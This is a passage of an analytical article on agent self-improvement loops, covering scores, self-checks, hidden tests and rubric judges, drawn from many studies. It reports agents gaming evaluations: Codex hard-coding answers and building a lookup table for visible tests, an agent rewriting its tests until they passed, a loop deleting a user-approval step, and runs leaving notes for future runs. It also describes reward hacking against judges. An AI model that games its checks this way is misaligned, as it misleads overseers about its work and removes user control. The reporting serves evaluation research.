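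Codex's large lead over Claude Code (an average score of 0.007 against 0.078) is suspect because Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, some of them answers to individual recordings. The harness made this easy because it scored the agents on the same recordings they were working with and printed the expected answers in its failure reports.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then set aside 107 recordings, removed the answers from the reports, told both agents about the hidden test and isolated each run. The memorised answers disappeared. On the hidden recordings, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121, counting only errors in finding and splitting verses. So Codex's underlying method was good, and its extra work on the visible score was wasted but harmless. The researchers introduced all four precautions together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

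The isolation was introduced because one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and Claude Code had twice saved notes addressed to future runs. Freezing the evaluation file, as Karpathy does, would not have prevented either. *ATTUNE* (2026), a loop for speeding up the training of language models, goes further by putting fixed checks outside the agent. These checks block changes that would alter the objective and determine which measurements count.

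The best program, which now runs in the app, scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings (lower is better), compared with 0.760 for the pipeline that people had built over several months. This tenfold difference overstates the improvement, because 0.5 of the old pipeline's score came from misjudging one of only two recordings that contained no recitation. Without that component, the difference is about threefold, which is still impressive for an hour's unattended work.

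### A score that missed what users needed

Langfuse makes software for managing the prompts that applications send to language models. It used the loop to improve a skill, a page of written instructions that an agent reads before doing a particular job. The job was to find the prompts scattered through a customer's code and move them into Langfuse. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* gives the target:

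*score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × efficiency*

A program computed all three parts of the score. It checked the migrated code for required patterns, counted the share of prompts moved, and rewarded agents that took fewer turns. Every version of the skill had to handle six sample projects. Over 14 experiments, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824.

Some of the changes were real improvements. Agents had kept writing variables with single braces where Langfuse requires double braces, so the loop moved that rule out of a table and into a prominent warning. It also added an instruction to list every prompt before editing any code, after which scores on the largest project settled above 0.88.

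The biggest gain came from deleting the step in which the user approves the plan. No user was present during the experiments, so agents that asked for approval never got an answer. Deleting the step raised correctness on three of the projects from 0 to 1, but it makes the skill worse for a customer whose code is about to be rewritten. The loop also removed two features that none of the sample projects used. It told agents to stop fetching the current documentation, which saved turns but would leave them following outdated instructions after the next update.

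Langfuse picked out the useful changes by hand and discarded the rest. The score was always calculated correctly and the evaluation was efficient enough to repeat, so Karpathy's condition held. But the score didn't measure the things Langfuse's staff would have objected to, and they discovered some of those only by reading what the loop had done. In a narrower task such as Liquid's, existing tests already checked for many of the problems people would have objected to.

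### Feedback as the limit

In *What's Easy Now?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, offers a more general rule, the feedback loop hypothesis. It holds that a task's difficulty for coding agents will eventually depend on how good the feedback on their attempts is, and that their abilities will extend only as far as accurate feedback does. He compares this to a circuit that produces square roots using an amplifier and a multiplier, neither of which can take a square root alone. The multiplier squares the amplifier's output, and the amplifier keeps adjusting that output until its square equals the input.

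Based on this hypothesis, Brooker expects system software such as a database's storage engine to become easier to build than a website, reversing the common ranking. Although the website is easier in a single attempt, the storage engine has a fairly simple specification that a program can check. The website has to be easy for people to use, and people give feedback slowly and inconsistently.

There is some direct evidence that agents depend on having a score or concrete target. When *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up scientific code, withheld the scores, the agents' optimisation slowed on both groups of programs tried. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that an agent told only to keep going, without a concrete target, tends to stop again after a marginal change.

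But accurate feedback isn't enough. Every method that Ferreira and colleagues compared got feedback from the same exact measure, yet some did worse than random search. Two methods that relied on a language model to choose settings ran out of memory in 48 and 61 percent of their trials, about the same as random choice at 56 percent, although they had the full history of earlier failures. The feedback must also measure what the user wants, and Langfuse's score accurately measured something else. If "accurate" includes this requirement, the hypothesis seems to be the right standard for judging tasks, but it is less useful for predicting which tasks will have good feedback.

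### Replacing the number with an opinion

Many tasks have no number to improve. The obvious substitute is a judge model that decides whether the new version is better than the old one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 percent help, and the loop keeps every change the judge approves.

| Checker is right | Helpful changes kept | Unhelpful changes kept | Share of kept changes that help |
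|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 80% of the time | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 65% of the time | 130 | 280 | 32% |

Because unhelpful proposals outnumber helpful ones four to one, more than two thirds of the changes kept by a checker that is right 65 percent of the time are useless or harmful. This checker also keeps 410 changes, compared with the better checker's 230, so its log appears to show more progress.

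The calculation assumes that 20 percent of proposals help throughout. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrote their own instructions, and after the first rewrite, between 4 and 39 percent of proposals were improvements. The share falls as the easy gains run out. At 3 percent, only 37 percent of the changes kept by even the 95 percent checker would help. Karpathy's run produced about 20 useful changes in 700, so it needed a very precise score.

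It also assumes that the checker is equally accurate on good and bad changes, so that the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *f* from the dinner plan example add up to one. When most proposals are bad, *c* matters more than *f*. If a strict checker catches 95 percent of bad changes and wrongly rejects 35 percent of good ones, 76 percent of the changes it keeps help. If it instead catches 65 percent of bad changes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones, that share is 40 percent.

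Finally, the calculation counts changes without accounting for their size. A loop with the 65 percent checker makes the product steadily worse if good and bad changes are equally large, but only accumulates clutter if most unhelpful changes are neutral. Large effects are also easier to judge than small ones, so a real checker's accuracy will vary between proposals.

### What more measurement can repair

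Judging each proposal several times helps if the errors are independent. If each verdict is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 83 percent of the time, which raises the share of accepted proposals that are real gains from 32 to 55 percent. Reaching 95 percent accuracy takes 29 verdicts per proposal.

Measured speeds are noisy too, but the remedy is well understood. In *BOXBOX* (2026), an agent kept finding speed-ups that vanished under controlled measurement. The fix was a rule to keep an unchanged copy of the program, warm up both versions, run them alternately several times, and compare the medians and the spread. Across 1,080 runs in *FrontierRefactor* (2026), agents that completed at least ten measurement cycles succeeded 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for the others. More capable or careful agents may measure more, so repetition may not explain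 the whole difference.

When the score is an average over test questions, the equivalent is to use more questions. Hu and Tang's loops used the same questions throughout, and kept the best of four rewrites whenever it beat the current version. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones, an effect known as the winner's curse. The final version's score overstated its accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. In one experiment with 16 questions, a model refined instructions that were already competent. The reported gain was 12.5 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

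The loop can also use a stricter rule for accepting changes. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The test compares the old and new versions on the same questions and skips those where both are right or both wrong. A stake of 1 grows by half whenever the new version wins and shrinks by half whenever it loses. The loop accepts the change only if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A change that is no better has at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted. In trials with one real improvement hidden among noisy proposals, 30 to 42 percent of the changes accepted under the usual rule of keeping any higher score were false. The betting test accepted the real improvement and essentially nothing else.

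Hu and Tang, by contrast, found that the strict rules they tested over whole runs did not beat the usual rule, partly because the strict rules also rejected real gains. Larger question sets improved the final result on one task, sorting questions by type, but not on school mathematics. They recommend instead scoring the first and latest versions on questions the loop has never used. This check does not improve the product, but with 64 such questions it reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget.

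None of this fixes a checker that is consistently wrong. If a judge model is biased towards longer answers, most of its nine verdicts will go to the longer answer, and splitting the judgement into a rubric helps only if the criteria leave less room for that bias. Even if Langfuse had run its six projects a hundred times for each version, the loop would still have deleted the approval step.

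## Command-line agents that check their own solutions

Karpathy's agent got its score from a file that nobody changes. Most agents have no such score and must invent their own checks. They run the program they have just written, look at the output, and decide whether to continue. This loop is already general, because the agent makes up a new check for each task and nobody has to redesign anything by hand. Its weak point is the quality of the checks, which can't be judged from a final grade. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a way to grade the solution when the agent first checks it.

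They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. An official program grades the result, and the agent never sees the grade. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the tasks for version 2.1, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL query when its grading tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect.

### Grading the first complete solution

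Ten models attempted every task three times in the same simple harness, whose basic prompt didn't tell the agent to verify anything. Three judge models then read each transcript and marked the tool call after which the agent first had a solution complete enough to hand in. They also recorded whether the agent then looked for outside evidence that the solution worked, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error. Just saying that the work looked correct didn't count as a check.

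Luo and colleagues then started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point, and ran the official grader there. This let them compare the agent's verdict on its solution with the grader's result at that point, and both with the final result.

In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that *n + m = m + n* in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The model GLM-5.2 filled in the missing steps, but the replay showed that this first solution was wrong. The agent then ran Coq's compiler, which rejected one line. The agent replaced that line, compiled the proof again without errors, and stopped. The final solution passed grading.

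| Average over ten models | |
|---|---|
| First solutions that were right | 31.93% |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions that the check caught (*c*) | 61.43% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.65% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.25% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired (*r*) | 49.36% |
| Final solutions that were right | 57.34% |

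Checking and revising raised the success rate by an average of 25.4 percentage points, with gains for individual models ranging from 14.6 to 36.5 points. But when an agent's first check found no problems, the solution was correct only about half the time. The labels behind these figures are imperfect. On 20 transcripts with human-reviewed labels, the individual judges got everything right 77 to 87 percent of the time, though a majority vote should do better.

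The 51.52 percent covers only the first round of checks, not the final solution. Multiplying each model's share of wrong first solutions by its catch rate and fix rate gives the gain from errors caught in that round, which averages about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. Most of the other 7 or so points probably came from errors that the first round missed and later work corrected. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these late corrections seem to account for nearly half the gain. The first solution is also often a draft that the agent hasn't yet run, like the Coq proof, so part of the 25.4 points comes from running the code before submitting it.

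Across the ten models, fix rate and final accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). This suggests but does not establish that repair is the main thing to improve, because ten models is a small sample and a model that is good at repairing solutions is probably good at most of the task.

### Learning to check from a stronger model

Luo and colleagues also tried to train three smaller Qwen3.5 models to check their solutions better. The small model worked on a task until it had a complete solution. The stronger GLM-5.2 then took over the same terminal, checked the solution, repaired it if necessary and checked it again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended with a correct solution and trained the small model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part.

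Final accuracy rose by 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points. Training on GLM-5.2's complete runs on the same tasks added only 1.1 to 8.6 points. It also lowered the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems from public software projects, by 6 to 26 points. Training on the checks alone changed those scores by between −2.2 and +4.3 points. The likely reason for the difference is that a small model has to check its own mistakes, which a stronger model's runs rarely contain.

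Only part of the gain came from checking. On average, the trained models' first solutions improved by 5.5 points, and the gain after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. The trained models turned a right first solution into a wrong final one in less than 2 percent of runs.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass says about a solution depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let *q* be the share of first solutions that are right. Right solutions that pass make up *q*(1 − *f*) of all attempts, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. Wrong solutions that pass make up (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). The share of passed solutions that are right is therefore

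*q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − c)]*

The study's averages give *c* = 0.614 and *f* = 0.098, if the rare checks without a usable result count as alarms. With *q* = 0.319, 1,000 attempts produce 288 right solutions that pass and 263 wrong ones that pass, so 52 percent of the solutions that pass are right. With *q* = 0.9, the counts are 812 and 39, so 95 percent are right. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by the same factor in both cases, (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*), or about 2.3, so the percentages differ only because the odds before the check differ.

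Alarms become less reliable as the agent improves. At *q* = 0.319, 93 percent of alarms point to a real error. At *q* = 0.9, 1,000 attempts produce 61 correct alarms and 88 false ones, so only 41 percent point to a real error. A strong agent that acted on every alarm would edit right solutions more often than wrong ones. By Dastidar's condition, it would still end up with more right solutions at the study's average fix rate, provided it spoiled fewer than about 35 percent of the right solutions it flagged.

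The measured rates for six of the ten models show how far the averages can mislead:

| Model | First solution right | Errors caught | Passed solutions that were right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
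| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 78.7% |

With each model's own rates, the formula reproduces the measured value of a pass to within one point for all ten models. This tests the arithmetic more than it tests any theory, because the formula follows from the definitions. The catch rate is harder to predict. The weakest model caught 70 percent of its errors and GPT-5.5 only half, perhaps because a stronger agent's remaining errors are subtler. With GPT-5.5's rates, the value of a pass at *q* = 0.9 would be 94 percent.

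Few agents are in that position yet. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists a top score of 87.4 percent after all checking, which GPT-6 Astra reached in Codex in September 2026. Harder tasks also lower *q*. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the best score that Snorkel AI lists is 42.7 percent, for Opus 5. A general loop would have to handle both easy and hard tasks, and a result of "no errors found" would deserve much less trust on the hard ones.

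### Outside feedback against home-made checks

An agent's own checks can miss errors because they repeat its misunderstanding. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed attempts at finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure responds to loads. In 71 cases, or 28.5 percent, the agent's program and the reference calculation it used as a check shared an untested assumption or error. In another case, the agent revised its tests until they passed without changing the program, which then failed three of five outside checks. A checker written by a separate system might avoid the shared assumption, unless that system misreads the task in the same way.

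*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own checks with outside feedback. Seven models wrote control software for a small chip that ran simulated equipment, such as a pump filling a tank. Each model tried five tasks, three times apiece, in four settings. In the first, the agent had one attempt and no testing tools. In the second, it could build, run and test its software freely before a single submission. In the other two, it could submit repeatedly to hidden tests, which returned only a pass or fail in one setting and a detailed account of what had gone wrong in the other.

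| Model | One blind attempt | Own checks | Pass or fail | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (of 15) | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (of 15) | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (of 15) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (of 15) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Three smaller Qwen models (of 45) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| All (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

Checks that the agents wrote themselves added two successes in 105 runs, which could easily be chance, while detailed outside feedback added nineteen. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs per model and setting can reliably detect only differences of about 45 points, so the results are weak evidence about any individual model. The comparison also favors outside feedback, because agents that received it could keep submitting until something passed, and the tests that guided them also determined their score.

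The near-zero gain from self-checking seems to contradict the 25-point gain on TerminalBench. The kind of error may explain the difference. A compiler rejects a broken proof even if the agent never thought to look for the fault. But in the pump task, the controller must leave the pump as it is while the tank is between 30 and 80 percent full, and switch it off if the sensor sends no reading for more than a second. An agent can test the low and high thresholds, see that both work, and never test the cases it got wrong.

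Newer models still have this weakness. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code the agent had left behind. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents finished 51 percent of the chains on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, finished 67 percent. When models had to judge whether finished code was correct, they were right 53 percent of the time.

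In the next part of the experiment, agents received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and they had one chance to repair the mistake. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain was modest, even though the checker never raised a false alarm, because agents repaired only between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When the message named the failing test, they repaired between a quarter and a half. Repairs also did some damage, as 3 to 9 percent more of the chains had a test that passed and then failed.

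Agents tend to leave their mistakes uncorrected when nobody points them out. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend a software feature in stages without telling them whether earlier stages had worked. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages but completed only 28.5 percent of whole features.

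### Visible tests and longer programs

Giving the agent a test suite, instead of leaving it to write one, removes some of these problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problems that remain, using 30 tasks that ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent could run visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would, without adding requirements beyond the specification.

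Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, partly because some large programs divide easily into separate parts.

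In a typical failure, an agent working on a database task wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the parts couldn't work together on a single query. The program scored 100 percent on the visible tests and 35 percent on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, a term that suggests cheating, although they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

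The clearest exploit came from Codex, which had to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. The table scored 97 percent on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53 and 43 percent on the same two sets. The outer loop replaced it with the table, which had the higher visible score.

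Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three outer loops in the study, which included a plain Ralph-style loop and an autoresearch loop. More rounds did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. In the same team's earlier experiments on speeding up code for graphics chips, the visible score improved without a gain in real performance on 26 percent of tasks after 10 steps and on 58 percent after 100.

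Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. The researchers suggest that more tests help when the agent could do the work and lacked only the feedback. Even a thorough test suite can leave out a whole kind of requirement. Claude's C Compiler, which Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. It scored 83.3 percent on SpecBench's hidden tests, losing points mostly because it accepted invalid programs, which were absent from the collection it was built against.

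### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

Hidden tests check only whether code behaves correctly, but the people who maintain a project want more than that from new code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared passing tests with meeting maintainers' standards. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large public projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none ready to be merged into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had needed for the whole task.

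In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, mixed with human ones and with the authors' names removed. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes, all of which their projects had previously accepted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not be merged. Some of the rejected AI changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem.

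These results come from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to the reviews. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the faults. Some of the maintainers' demands, such as formatting rules, are easy to turn into automatic checks. A test for needlessly long code is harder to write, and the maintainers' treatment of the human changes suggests they wouldn't always agree on which code is too long.

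## Reports and designs graded against written criteria

The maintainers in METR's study objected to code that was long-winded or ignored conventions, faults that no test suite had measured. A rubric can turn objections like these into a list of criteria, and a judge model can mark each one as met or unmet. The number met is a rough metric of progress. A report that meets six criteria out of seven is further along than one that meets five, and the agent can work on the unmet criterion next. This metric is much coarser than the one in Karpathy's loop, because a report can get much better or worse without any of the marks changing.

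### A writer and a separate grader

In May 2026, Anthropic opened Outcomes to developers as a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents in the cloud. The user writes a description of the work for a writer agent and a rubric for a grader. After each draft, the service starts a new grader with the same model and tools as the writer. The grader has its own context window, so it sees the draft but not the reasoning behind it. It judges the draft on each criterion and explains what is missing, and the writer revises. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop runs for at most three rounds by default, and users can raise the limit to 20.

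This grader can open files and fetch web pages, whereas the evaluator behind Claude Code's /goal command only reads the transcript. A run can also end as "failed" if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for instance if its criteria are for a file but the description specified a reply in the chat.

Anthropic advises users to write criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" instead of "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce noisy grades. Its own sample rubric, for a spreadsheet that values a company, is still partly vague. One criterion requires revenue from the last five fiscal years, which anyone can check, but another requires "reasonable" growth assumptions, so the grader has to decide what counts as reasonable.

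Long rubrics also make false alarms more likely. If a grader wrongly fails 5 percent of correct items, each independently, a flawless report with 13 items to check would pass only 51 percent of the time. Each false alarm also risks leading the writer to spoil something that was right.

### A brief on charging electric cars

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, shows a complete run. The writer had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast-charging stations in the United States. The task listed seven topics, including "demand charges" (fees that depend on a customer's peak power use) and "named-operator economics". The writer could cite at most six sources, each with a word-for-word quotation.

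The rubric was more specific. The section on demand charges had to give a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. The section on an operator had to give a company's net profit or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report and cite the filing itself on the website of the SEC, the American financial regulator. For every source, the grader had to fetch the page, find the exact quotation and decide whether it supported the claim.

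| Draft | Topics adequate | Source for the operator's loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 7 | A news article | Rejected; demand charges also lacked a figure |
| Second | 6 of 7 | A press release on the SEC's site | Rejected |
| Third | 7 of 7 | An annual report | Accepted |

The run took just under 13 minutes. In the second draft, the writer gave the 2024 loss of EVgo, a charging company, as $126.7 million and cited a document on the SEC's site. The grader identified it as an earnings press release that EVgo had attached to a different kind of filing. The rubric excluded press releases, so the grader sent the draft back, and the writer found the annual report.

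Nowicki and Bhat had written this distinction into the rubric, which the grader then applied. They note that both earlier drafts would have passed if graded against the task alone. The control code would run just as well on a brief about hospital staffing, but someone would have to know which hospital documents to trust.

Accepting the third draft was also a mistake under the rubric, which required the most recent report. The grader accepted the annual report for 2024. EVgo's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) covers 2025, and the company had filed it on 9 March, before the run on 6 May 2026. The grader didn't mention the date in any of its three passes. It also accepted a quotation that consists only of the heading of EVgo's table of results. The heading gives the years and the units but not the loss, so it doesn't support the claim. The figure may well be right for 2024.

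Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default. If the rubric requires only that the brief cover demand charges, the grader can pass it after finding a paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. Their remedy is to make the grader produce evidence, such as a fetched page or a traced formula, before it passes anything. *ATLAS* (2026) reports the same tendency in a version of Self-Refine, where the feedback model accepted the first draft on most questions, so the loop ended before any revision.

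Nowicki and Bhat also suggest anticipating shortcuts. Under their rubric, the grader may not confirm a quotation from a copy of a dead page, because the writer could swap in a copy from an unreliable site. A rubric should define what counts as proof and leave the method open, since a check that depends on one command is silently skipped when that command is unavailable. It should also list what the grader must ignore, or the loop will spend its rounds on style. For people without a rubric, they recommend giving Claude a good example of the finished product and asking what makes it good.

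### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised success rates by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, and that the largest gains were on the hardest tasks. On internal benchmarks, success rates rose by 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint slides.

Anthropic doesn't disclose the number of tasks, the success rates before the change, the models, the cost or the method of final grading. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether 8.4 percent means percentage points or a relative increase. If the rate started at 50 percent and the increase is relative, the gain is 4.2 percentage points. A loop that revises against a rubric will also do better when the same rubric sets the final score.

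An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, reports the same "up to 10 points" for the service as a whole in tests of producing structured files, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the grader. The figures are consistent with a useful product but provide little evidence about which tasks it helps.

Anthropic says Outcomes also works for subjective quality, such as whether a text matches a brand's voice. Its example is Spiral, a writing tool that scores each draft against its maker's editorial principles and the user's style, and returns only the drafts that pass. Anthropic gives no measurement of whether users prefer those drafts.

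### Grading taste

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a more detailed attempt to grade taste in a March 2026 article on harness design. When he asked agents to judge their own web designs, they praised mediocre work. He therefore gave the judging to a separate agent, with four criteria:

- *Design quality*: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- *Originality*: whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards.
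- *Craft*: spacing, contrast and other technical basics.
- *Functionality*: whether people can find what they need and use it.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so he gave more weight to design quality and originality. He also showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores, to bring its judgment closer to his. The evaluator used each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The designing agent then either refined the page or started again in another style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

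Scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. By the ninth round, the agent had made a polished but unsurprising dark page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery in which visitors walk through doorways from room to room. Rajasekaran had not seen anything like it come from just one attempt.

Even the first version of a page, before any feedback, was noticeably better than one made without the criteria. Part of the improvement therefore came from telling the designer what to aim for, which doesn't require a loop. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria also unintentionally made the designs look more alike. He regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so the loop could make a page worse by his standards.

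Rajasekaran then adapted the method to whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through it like a user. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it done. For one level editor, they set 27 criteria. The evaluator scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a stage failed if any of these scores was low.

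He tested the harness on a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a commentary on the article, a single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked fine, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a working game, although one level contained a wall too high to jump. The comparison covers only one run of each, judged by the harness's designer, and the harness also had a planner and spent over twenty times as much. The evaluator probably helped, since its logs record specific bugs that the builder then had to fix.

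In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the program. Its testing was also superficial. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds until he found the grading reasonable. The general pattern of builder and evaluator therefore carried over from web pages to applications, but he rewrote the criteria and tuned the evaluator by hand.

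After Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator check the application only after the builder had finished. Building a music production program then took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found in its first review that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in its second that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It couldn't hear the music, so its feedback on musical taste was less useful. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone, which agrees with Dastidar's arithmetic.

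### When a model can't use what it sees

A loop for visual work depends on the model noticing what is wrong in an image. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) tested this ability on a task with exact answers. A small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, received a photograph and a phrase such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left", and had to draw a box around the right object. The program then drew the model's box in red on the photograph and asked the model to correct any error. It repeated this step once. An answer counted as right if the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes was at least half of the total area they covered.

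The untrained model's first box was right 79.6 percent of the time, and its last box was right 17.0 percent of the time. Tripathy and Krishnan then trained the model to revise, first by having it imitate worked corrections and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

| Box that counts | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6% | 79.4% |
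| Last of three | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| The one the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| The best, chosen using the answer | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The model did better by keeping its first box than by following any revision rule a real user could apply. An earlier version of their paper reported only the last row and concluded that revision helps. That row depends on picking the best box, which requires already knowing the answer.

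In a further test, the program drew the correct box on the photograph in place of the model's own. After imitation training, the model's next box had an average overlap of 0.64 with the right answer, compared with 0.63 when it saw its own box. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.68 and 0.67. The model didn't follow a wrong box, so it wasn't copying whatever it saw, though a wrong box did make its answers worse. The model was still instructed to look for errors, so it could have benefited from the correct box only by recognising that it was right.

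This result comes from one small model locating objects, so it is only weak direct evidence about Rajasekaran's loop, in which a larger model received a written critique from a separate evaluator. But both loops sometimes produced their best version before the end, and neither had a dependable way to identify it.

### Better on the rubric but not in fact

The main objection to rubric loops is that an agent may learn to raise the judge's scores without improving the work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay for grammar, depth, detail and style, and another copy rewrote it. Three human annotators then scored every version using the same rubric, without knowing its history.

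With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores levelled off and finally fell. The judge and the humans agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its later essays rose. The gap between judge and humans was widest when the judge and the writer could see the same earlier drafts and feedback. When one of them saw more of that history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A GPT-3.5 judge that saw only one essay at a time also gave scores close to the human ones. This is good evidence for starting a fresh grader each round, as Outcomes does, though a fresh grader running the same model as the writer can still miss the same flaws.

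Those models are old, but the same question remains open for newer ones. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write patent applications and revise them over four rounds. A judge scored five qualities from 1 to 10. With little reasoning, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the writer received the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it was told only to improve the draft. With more reasoning, the score rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report and to 6.73 without it. Revising without feedback therefore produced about 70 percent of the gain seen with the report at the lower reasoning setting, and about half at the higher one.

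A patent attorney separately scored 22 drafts on the same scale:

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to the patent office's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

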